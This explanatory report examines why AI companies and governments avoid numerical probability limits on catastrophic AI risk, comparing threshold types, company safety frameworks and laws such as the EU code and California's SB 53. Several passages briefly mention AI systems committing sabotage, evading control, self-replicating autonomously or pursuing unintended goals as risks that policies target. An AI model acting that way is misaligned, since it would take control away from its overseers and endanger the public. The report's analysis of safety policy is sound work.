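# Why AI companies and governments avoid numerical limits on catastrophic risk

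## What is a quantified risk threshold?

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its most capable AI models, known as frontier models. These policies cover catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or many billions of dollars in damage, such as a biological attack prepared with a model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or developers losing control of an AI system. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) surveys twelve published policies.

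AI companies' safety policies contain plenty of numbers, but almost no company states what probability of catastrophe it would accept. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, reviewers still complained that updated frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds".

A threshold is a level fixed in advance at which a policy calls for further action. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a two-step "if-then" structure. First, the company checks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without extra safeguards. If it does, the company adds safeguards and then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough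 to release the model or train it further.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. Tests can show whether a model has the capability, but whether the remaining risk is small enough depends on what "sufficiently" means. This is a worded threshold, one that relies on undefined terms of degree where it could use a probability.

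### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes thresholds by what they measure: computing power, capability, outcome or risk.

Compute thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The count is easy to understand and measure, but it is a crude guide to danger because better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computing, and many large models are harmless. The Forum regards it as at best a first filter.

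A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, regardless of how likely that is to cause harm. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Companies use this type more than any other.

With an outcome threshold, the company first identifies a catastrophic outcome and then works out what could lead to it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists such outcomes, including the spread of known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. For each outcome, Meta describes scenarios that could lead to it and asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to any of them.

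Risk thresholds limit the probability and size of the harm itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives an example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, and leaves others to set X and Y. The Forum accepts that this type of threshold has the most direct link to what society cares about, but holds that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably enough to apply it.

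A company may call something a risk threshold without quantifying the risk. Meta, for example, uses the term for its three tiers ("critical", "high" and "moderate or lower"), none of which includes a probability.

### Probability, size and period

A quantified risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a harm of a given size over a given period. A hypothetical example is "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more."

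The time period is the part of a risk threshold most likely to be left out. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold by probability and severity alone, and so does the Forum. But "a 1% chance of catastrophe" means little without "per year" or "per decade". A 1% chance every year is about a 9.6% chance over ten years, nearly ten times the risk of 1% per decade. It matters just as much whether the limit covers one company or all of them together. If twelve companies each run an independent 1 in 10,000 yearly risk, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 1 in 830 a year.

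Many of the numbers in AI policy fall outside this definition. Some describe severity. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. That specifies how bad an event must be to count, but not how likely such an event may be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this point in grading OpenAI's risk tolerance, meaning the most risk an organisation says it will accept. Other numbers are test scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that xAI and Magic, two AI developers, tie their thresholds to results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A promise to retest a model every six months would also put a number in a policy, but that number would only set a schedule.

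The same is true of a recent proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for industry-wide limits on AI development with perplexity as the shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction, so a minimum allowed score would limit capability. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", which is also a limit on capability.

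A risk threshold sets how large a risk may become before somebody has to act, so an estimate of risk is not a threshold, even if it gives a probability, a size of harm and a period. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, reports that experts put the probability of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 10% or higher over the next five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The experts were estimating the risk if things carry on as they are.

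### One danger, written four ways

Suppose a company worries that its model might help someone make a biological weapon. It could write that concern into its policy as any of the four types. Every figure below is invented.

| Type | The rule | What the company must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | We run biosecurity tests on any model whose training took more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations. | The number of operations |
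| Capability | We add safeguards if novices working with the model complete 40% of the laboratory steps towards a known pathogen. | The result of a trial |
| Outcome | We withhold any model that would substantially contribute to an untrained group releasing a pathogen and killing 1,000 people. | Whether the model's contribution is "substantial" |
| Risk | We release a model only if the chance of someone using it in a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or more is below 1 in 10,000 a year. | The probability of such an attack |

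All four rules contain a number, but only the last one limits a probability. To apply it, the company has to estimate each step from model to harm. Suppose two groups a year try to use the model for an attack, each has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, and a group that gets past them has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people. Multiplying these gives 2 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 1 in 500 a year, which is twenty times the limit. If better safeguards cut the 10% to 0.4%, the result falls to 1 in 12,500 a year, and the company may release the model.

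The model is as capable as before, and its score in the laboratory trial would be the same. People outside the company can also change the risk. If ten groups a year make the attempt instead of two, the risk rises to 1 in 2,500 and exceeds the limit again, even though the model and its safeguards are unchanged. Ziosi and colleagues object to capability thresholds because they capture the possibility of harm but often neglect outside factors, such as who is trying to cause it. Including those factors requires someone to put a figure on each of them.

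### Expected deaths and the chance of a catastrophe

A probability and a size can be multiplied into a single figure, the expected harm. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 100,000 people works out at

1/10,000 × 100,000 = 10 expected deaths a year.

A hazard that is certain to kill ten people every year causes ten expected deaths a year, and so does a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of a billion deaths. A limit of ten expected deaths a year would allow both and treat them as equally bad.

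A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 100,000 deaths averages ten deaths a year, but there are reasons not to treat it as equivalent to ten deaths every year. Hospitals, governments and families can cope with ten deaths a year, and everyone has time to learn what is going wrong. They may not be able to cope with 100,000 deaths at once, or have time to learn from them. The average also doesn't match what would happen in any actual year, since no year would have ten deaths and about 99 centuries in 100 would pass without any.

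A limit on the chance of a catastrophe gives different results for the same cases. Suppose a rule limits the yearly probability of an event killing 1,000 or more people to 1 in 100,000. The 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths exceeds the limit by a factor of ten, while the steady ten deaths a year pass. But 900 deaths every year would also pass, because no single event reaches 1,000. The remote chance of a billion deaths passes too, because the same limit applies whether an event kills a thousand people or a billion.

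Safety engineers often set separate limits for disasters of different sizes. They draw these limits as a line on an F–N diagram, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of events that kill a given number of people (N) or more. A hypothetical line might allow a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 for events that kill at least 1,000 people, and 1 in 10 million for those that kill at least 100,000. The permitted chance falls a thousandfold when deaths rise a hundredfold, so this line is stricter on the largest disasters than a limit based only on expected deaths would be. The AI experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues disagreed, on average, with having a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks. Their mean response was −0.67 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

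### Absolute and marginal risk

Whoever sets a quantified risk threshold must decide whether it limits absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, and marginal risk is the increase over the risk that would exist without the model.

Suppose the chance of a deadly attack carried out with a certain model's help is 4 in 10,000 a year. Without the model, some of those attackers would succeed using textbooks, a search engine or a rival's model, and the chance would still be 3 in 10,000. The absolute risk is 4 in 10,000, and the marginal risk, which is the increase due to the model, is 1 in 10,000. A company with a limit of 2 in 10,000 has exceeded it if the limit applies to absolute risk, but not if it applies to marginal risk. The template from Koessler and colleagues is a marginal limit because it uses the words "must not increase by more than".

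Companies have a fair argument for counting only the risk that their own model adds. Withholding a model prevents little harm if the same help is available elsewhere, and a developer that holds to a fixed standard may lose ground to less careful ones. But what is available elsewhere keeps changing. If ten models appear one after another, and each adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 to a world that already contains the others, every one of them passes a limit of 2 in 10,000, even though together they add 1 in 1,000. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

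Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, would show how risk accumulates, and some developers do this. Ziosi and colleagues found that others compare a new model with human performance, their own previous model or competitors' models. Two companies could therefore publish the same percentage but mean different things by it.

### Flexibility and evaluability

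Companies that prefer qualitative thresholds to numerical ones tend to cite flexibility, meaning room to change tests, safeguards or decisions as knowledge changes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft, which defends its qualitative thresholds because they "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the understanding of AI risk is still at an early stage. This flexibility is a real advantage, because a company that commits to one test may find a year later that the test is too easy or measures the wrong thing.

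Avoiding numerical limits may reduce evaluability, the degree to which informed outsiders with the same evidence would agree on whether a company has kept a commitment or a model has crossed a threshold.

Experts seem to care more about whether outsiders can verify a threshold than about whether it is numerical. Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts about 98 statements, and the statement that external actors should be able to verify thresholds had the highest average agreement (1.56). On whether thresholds should be numerical or at least semi-numerical, 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement. The researchers did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so the survey may overstate enthusiasm for them. Still, the results suggest that many people who want verifiable limits are undecided about whether a limit must be a number to be verifiable.

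AI companies and governments have some reason to hesitate over numerical limits. Two outsiders with access to the training records would agree at once on whether a model had passed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but they would learn very little about biological weapons from it. They would probably also agree on the result of the laboratory trial, but they might well disagree about whether "substantially contribute" applied.

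A probability limit is the harder case because two outsiders can agree on what it means and still disagree about whether a company meets it. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, one may estimate the risk at 1 in 2,000 and the other at 1 in 50,000, so they disagree about whether the company may release its model. But they can see that their estimates differ by a factor of 25, and they can compare their assumptions, from the number of attackers to the strength of the safeguards, to find the source of the difference. If the limit instead relied on a word like "substantially", they might not know whether they disagreed about the model or about what the word meant.

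## Which numbers do AI companies' safety policies contain, and which do they leave out?

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The paper grades twelve safety policies against 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance, and gives a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

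Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The researchers think a framework should express tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. Instead, they often found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable conditions.

They also calculated that a company that copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the category that includes risk tolerance. A company that wants to state how much risk it will accept therefore has no good example to follow. SaferAI's researchers suggest that governance scores higher because it has precedents in other industries, while analysing the risks of frontier AI may require methods that people are still developing.

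They give two reasons for wanting an explicit risk tolerance. First, a company that states no tolerance still has one in practice, because its choice of safeguards determines how much risk it accepts, but outsiders can't easily examine it. Second, a stated tolerance makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. If a company raises its limit from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 1,000, anyone can see that it now accepts ten times the risk. A company that promises only "acceptable" risk can weaken its safeguards and still say that its standard never changed.

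SaferAI graded documents, so a company's score does not reflect its conduct if it does more or less than it writes down. The graders also looked for the presence of commitments rather than their quality, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. Their criteria favoured numbers because they came from a risk management framework that calls for a stated probability, which Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, had published with colleagues earlier in 2025. A company that had thought hard and concluded that nobody can yet estimate such a probability would still lose marks. The low scores are therefore good evidence that companies have not stated a tolerance, but much weaker evidence that they should have.

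### What the largest developers put a figure on

SaferAI's scores predate several policy rewrites in 2026, but the gap remains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains no probability of harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which the company was still applying in September 2026, contains none either.

Google DeepMind comes closer to setting thresholds in terms of risk. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines several thresholds by "additional expected harm at severe scale", but gives no figure for the probability or size of that harm.

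| Company and policy | Severity | Capability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | For novel biological and chemical weapons, consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | AI that doubles the rate of AI progress, or could replace all the company's researchers at a cost "within a factor of 5" | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | AI that produces a new generation of models in "1/5th the wall-clock time" | None |
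| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Harm "at severe scale" | AI that substantially speeds up AI progress compared with historical rates | None |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Listed outcomes, such as the spread of known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons | A model that would "substantially contribute" to one of those outcomes | None |

Microsoft, with its qualitative thresholds, and xAI, with its benchmark scores, fit the same pattern.

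OpenAI's and Anthropic's entries in the severity column differ by a factor of about a thousand. OpenAI counts thousands of deaths as severe, while Anthropic's benchmark for novel weapons is COVID-19, which killed millions of people. If both companies promised to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, they would therefore be promising very different things. A pathogen release that killed 5,000 people would be a severe harm under OpenAI's definition but would fall far short of Anthropic's benchmark.

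Anthropic applies the COVID-19 comparison only to novel weapons. Elsewhere it uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the words, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Some laws define the term with specific thresholds, and Anthropic deals with those laws in separate documents.

### Numbers for deadlines, words for odds

Most of the numbers in Anthropic's current policy are about procedure. The company promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers its models pose. Each report must describe the models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. At least 200 employees must receive the full text, and Anthropic will ask outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving it. These commitments are easy to check, at least for someone inside the company.

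Other numbers describe the people who might misuse a model. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace a specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom such a team would have had to recruit if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. Fixing the baseline at 2023 stops the standard from drifting as models improve.

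In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Outsiders with the right records could verify this time limit, but it doesn't specify how dangerous a model is allowed to be once the 14 days are over.

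Anthropic uses words rather than numbers to describe how likely a catastrophe may be. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that users "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". For AI systems with access to sensitive assets, it recommends that developers argue that the systems will not commit sabotage that permanently leaves the world with "substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe.

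Both of these are limits on probability, since "more likely" and "higher odds" describe increases in probability, but Anthropic doesn't specify how large an increase would count. Suppose an AI system's sabotage raised the odds of a global catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1.2 in 1,000. One reader might call that 20% rise substantial, while another might use the word only if the odds had at least doubled.

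Anthropic writes that its approach "leaves flexibility in how risk thresholds are evaluated", but acknowledges that one actor's view of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would like third parties to settle such differences by deciding which safety arguments are good enough.

Until then, the company weighs risks against benefits. In each Risk Report, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each threat and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. If their case depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to justify a dangerous model by citing the risks its rivals pose, but they set no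 probability above which a risk is automatically unacceptable.

The results of these assessments also come in words. On its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The section headings in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) express the main conclusions in words that convey probability. One heading describes unknown severe and pervasive misalignment, in which a model consistently pursues goals its developers did not intend, as "very unlikely". Another describes one of the ways it might have arisen as "somewhat unlikely". These phrases show which of the two Anthropic considers less likely, but readers have no stated limit for judging whether "very unlikely" is good enough.

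Similarly, Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, since the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is a sensible objection to fatalism about forecasts, but not to setting a limit, because a limit is only useful for a risk that people can change.

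Secrecy explains some of the vagueness. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) says in a footnote to the weapons threshold that the company was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. Anthropic kept a list of particular capabilities that would prompt stronger safeguards, treated it as sensitive, and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. There is a good reason not to publish the list, since knowing which laboratory skills worry Anthropic might help the wrong people. That reason does not apply to risk tolerance, because a terrorist would learn nothing useful if Anthropic announced that it accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack.

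### OpenAI's policy during its rewrite

OpenAI's best-known number is in its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model can reach this threshold by producing a generation's worth of improvement in "1/5th the wall-clock time" that equivalent progress took in 2024. An improvement that took 20 weeks then would have to take four. Wall-clock time is calendar time, so the measure doesn't account for how many researchers or chips the company used.

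OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a fivefold speed-up, and Anthropic's threshold requires a twofold one. The two companies measure from different baselines, but a threefold speed-up could easily cross Anthropic's threshold and not OpenAI's. Neither company has published a calculation that links its multiple to a probability of catastrophe, so outsiders cannot tell how cautious either threshold is.

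OpenAI is less exact about safeguards. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the current version's more sensible structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the critic objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't say how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A filter that stops 90 in 100 attempts to get help with a weapon lets through ten times as many as one that stops 99, and a company could call either sufficient.

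In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices line up with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

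Two weeks later OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level that has suitable tools and access can discover new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack "many well-protected systems" with no human directing it along the way. The description contains no figure, and "many" and "well-protected" are open to interpretation. OpenAI was still willing to apply the label to its own model and accept the stronger safeguards that come with it.

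By late September OpenAI was moving towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

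A safety case must show that a system meets some standard. If the standard is a probability, the case must include a risk estimate that falls below it, but if the standard is only "acceptable risk", the company can make a long and careful argument without saying how much risk it considers acceptable.

### From a test score to a rate of progress

Anthropic has rewritten its trigger for dangerous autonomy and AI research several times since 2023, and the versions show how a number in a safety policy can change.

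The first version, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that succeeded on 50% of a set of autonomy tasks. The tasks were meant to give early warning of autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself and keeps itself running without human help. People looking at the same results would have agreed on whether a model had reached the threshold.

People might have disagreed about whether the threshold mattered. Anthropic later explained in its record of changes that it had wanted "some threshold" in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. By October 2024, it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not require stronger safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint. A model reaches the checkpoint if it can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it leads to more testing and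 faster preparation, but no longer triggers the safeguards automatically.

The 2024 rewrite also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had therefore changed the danger the trigger covered, which had been replication, as well as its number. Part of the new threshold covered a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, which Anthropic defined as two years of average progress in one year.

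It measured progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used in training with the gains from better methods. Anthropic estimated that three things had driven growth between 2018 and 2024:

- the computing power used to train frontier models grew 4.2 times a year;
- better algorithms were worth another 2.8 times a year;
- improvements made after the main training run were worth another 3 times a year.

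These three factors multiply to about 35 times a year (4.2 × 2.8 × 3 = 35.3). Two years of growth at that rate is 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to "~1000x". A model would cross the threshold if it caused effective compute to grow about a thousandfold in one year, or if Anthropic projected that it would.

The figure is less certain than it looks, because Anthropic took the first two inputs from published research but described the third, a threefold yearly gain from improvements after training, as an informal estimate. The threshold would be about 550 if the yearly gain were twofold and about 2,200 if it were fourfold. Because the calculation squares this rate, a twofold disagreement about it changes the threshold by a factor of four. Even so, the disagreement is easy to locate, and anyone who doubts the 3 can replace it and recalculate the threshold.

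In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the multiple but kept the idea behind it. Version 3.0 referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic acknowledged in April that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity might not double progress, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic meant the rate of progress.

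Version 3.4 followed in July with a longer test. For the test to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It measures the doubling against two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

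Anthropic's policy gives an example in which effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, so doubling the rate means growth of about 81-fold. This is lower than the earlier figure of 1,000-fold because the new example assumes slower normal growth, not because Anthropic cut its threshold. In both cases, the threshold is the normal yearly growth multiplied by itself.

The choice between the two baselines can change whether the trigger is met. Suppose growth without AI's help was historically ninefold a year, but would by now have slowed to threefold a year because chips were scarce. If AI research tools keep growth at ninefold, they have doubled the rate that Anthropic would otherwise expect, since two years of threefold growth (3 × 3 = 9) now happen in one. But growth has only matched the historical rate, so the trigger has not been met. Anthropic added this clarification in July, reasoning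 that progress in such a case might well continue at a steady pace rather than accelerate sharply. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The second way to meet the trigger has changed even more. In version 2.2, the threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of one entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026 the company judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed it, but warned that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". By version 3.4, the models instead had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, "within a factor of 5". If the human staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do the same work for $5 billion would count.

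The trigger is now more closely tied to the danger it is meant to detect, since a sudden acceleration in AI progress is more worrying than a model passing a set of tasks. But it is also harder for outsiders to apply. In 2024 they could have reconstructed the thousandfold figure from two published estimates and a guess. To apply version 3.4, they need Anthropic's data on past progress, its view of what would have happened without AI, and its expectations for models that do not exist yet. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic relied on its expectations for future models when it declared the threshold met in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026.

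### The argument over the 2024 rewrite

Anthropic most clearly chose flexibility over fixed numbers in the 2024 version of its safety policy. SaferAI called that version a step backwards, objecting that it replaced precisely defined thresholds with qualitative descriptions. In its 2025 study, the group argued that when a company changes its commitments without explaining why, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has adapted sensibly or weakened its standard.

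In 2023, Anthropic promised to use tests specified in advance. It later promised instead to make a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. In its record of changes, Anthropic explained that fixed tests may miss new risks or trigger warnings too early. It also said that its most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve each one in advance had become impractical.

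Anthropic also reviewed how well it had kept to the first version of its policy. It reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and had replaced some placeholder tasks without updating the policy. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the "6x scaling buffer", the safety margin that the policy required between the model under test and the dangerous threshold. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe.

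The missed deadline supports the critics' case. Anthropic could report that it was three days late only because it had set a date rather than a vague standard such as "sufficiently far". The company then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That may have been the right decision, but a company could use the same reasoning to relax almost any limit it had just missed, so the explanation needs checking against the quality of the tests that followed.

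Anthropic had a better case for dropping the fixed buffer. To show that a model was a factor of six short of a dangerous capability, its researchers had to predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do. They had no reliable way to do that, so they relied on rough predictions and recent experience. The new version of the policy replaced the buffer with a general requirement to estimate informally how further scaling would affect a model's abilities.

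The 2023 policy contained one precise number that worked and another that did not. Anthropic could measure the days between two rounds of testing, but its methods could not measure the distance to a capability that no model yet had. A probability of catastrophe is even harder to measure. In the same review, though, Anthropic expected that it might not be able to keep relying on rough judgement as models improved, writing that "quantitative predictions may become necessary".

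## What do governments ask for, and why do they rarely name a probability?

Governments usually require AI companies to have thresholds but let the companies decide where to set them. The main texts come from the 2024 summit in Seoul, the EU, California, New York and NIST, the US standards agency. Some give figures for the size of a model or a disaster, but none gives a figure for how likely a disaster is allowed to be.

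### The Seoul commitments

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds, to take input from trusted actors such as their home governments, and to give examples of intolerable situations. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds.

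The commitments are voluntary, and companies may base their thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use a model, or other factors. They also state that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This is a weak demand because it doesn't specify who should be able to make the assessment, so a company could argue that it complies if its own staff can do so.

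The wording suits risk thresholds better than the capability thresholds that most companies later wrote. Companies agreed to proceed only if "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risk is what remains after safeguards, which can lower it without changing the model's capabilities. A company with only a capability threshold therefore needs a separate limit on residual risk before anyone can tell whether it has kept its promise. OpenAI tries to set that limit in words, with "sufficiently minimized".

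At the Seoul summit, countries agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The declaration from the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, did not include any thresholds.

### How the EU's code changed between drafts

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most capable models, and the European Commission published the final version in July 2025.

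An earlier version, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), came closer to a common limit. It required companies to define, for each large-scale danger, at least one tier at which the risk would be unacceptable. They could express the tiers as capabilities, harmful scenarios or expected harm, but where possible the tiers were to be on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". Companies were also to follow any guidance from the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on which level of risk was unacceptable, so the Office could have set one limit for all of them.

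Under the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), providers were to define their own criteria for when safeguards had made a risk acceptable, according to a summary by the legal information service Lexis+. The drafters issued this version in March as the basis for a last round of changes.

The final chapter keeps that approach and sets no common scale. Each company describes and justifies its own tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to estimates of risk. A company may use other criteria only where tiers are unsuitable, and never for the dangers that the code singles out, such as biological weapons. A company that set a limit only on the probability of a biological attack would therefore not satisfy the code.

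The code does require companies to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each danger. But they may give the estimate in words, and one acceptable example is "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Another example gives percentages and a range of damage in euros, with letters in place of the figures. Companies must also estimate when their models will reach the next tier, and the code suggests using date ranges or probability distributions. The code evidently assumes that companies can put numbers on uncertain forecasts, although forecasting when a capability will arrive may be easier than forecasting what people will do with it.

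Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, stress that companies must fix their criteria in advance, so they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. This does constrain companies, but they may later revise their frameworks if they record what changed and why and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the new version. The regulator would notice at once if a company loosened a numerical limit, but would have to infer a looser view of "acceptable" risk from the company's tests and safeguards.

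### Fifty people, a billion dollars and a "material" risk

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework, and describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set those thresholds.

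SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

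The definition specifies the size of the harm but not its probability, and no figure elsewhere in the law would settle whether an unlikely harm counts as material. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model will contribute to an attack that kills a million people. A prosecutor could call that risk material because it amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. The company's lawyers could reply that an event expected once in 10,000 years is too remote to count.

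Legislators were more exact about the baseline. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are large general-purpose AI models, so a developer may cite a textbook to show that information was already available, but not a rival's chatbot. This prevents some of the gradual increase in risk that occurs when each company compares its model with the last one released.

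California's lawmakers also expected some of the numbers in SB 53 to go out of date. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. In doing so, it must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company or model falls under the law. The definition of catastrophic risk isn't on the list for review, so SB 53 doesn't require officials to consider verification when deciding how much risk is too much.

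### "Unreasonable" risk in New York, and NIST's silence on tolerance

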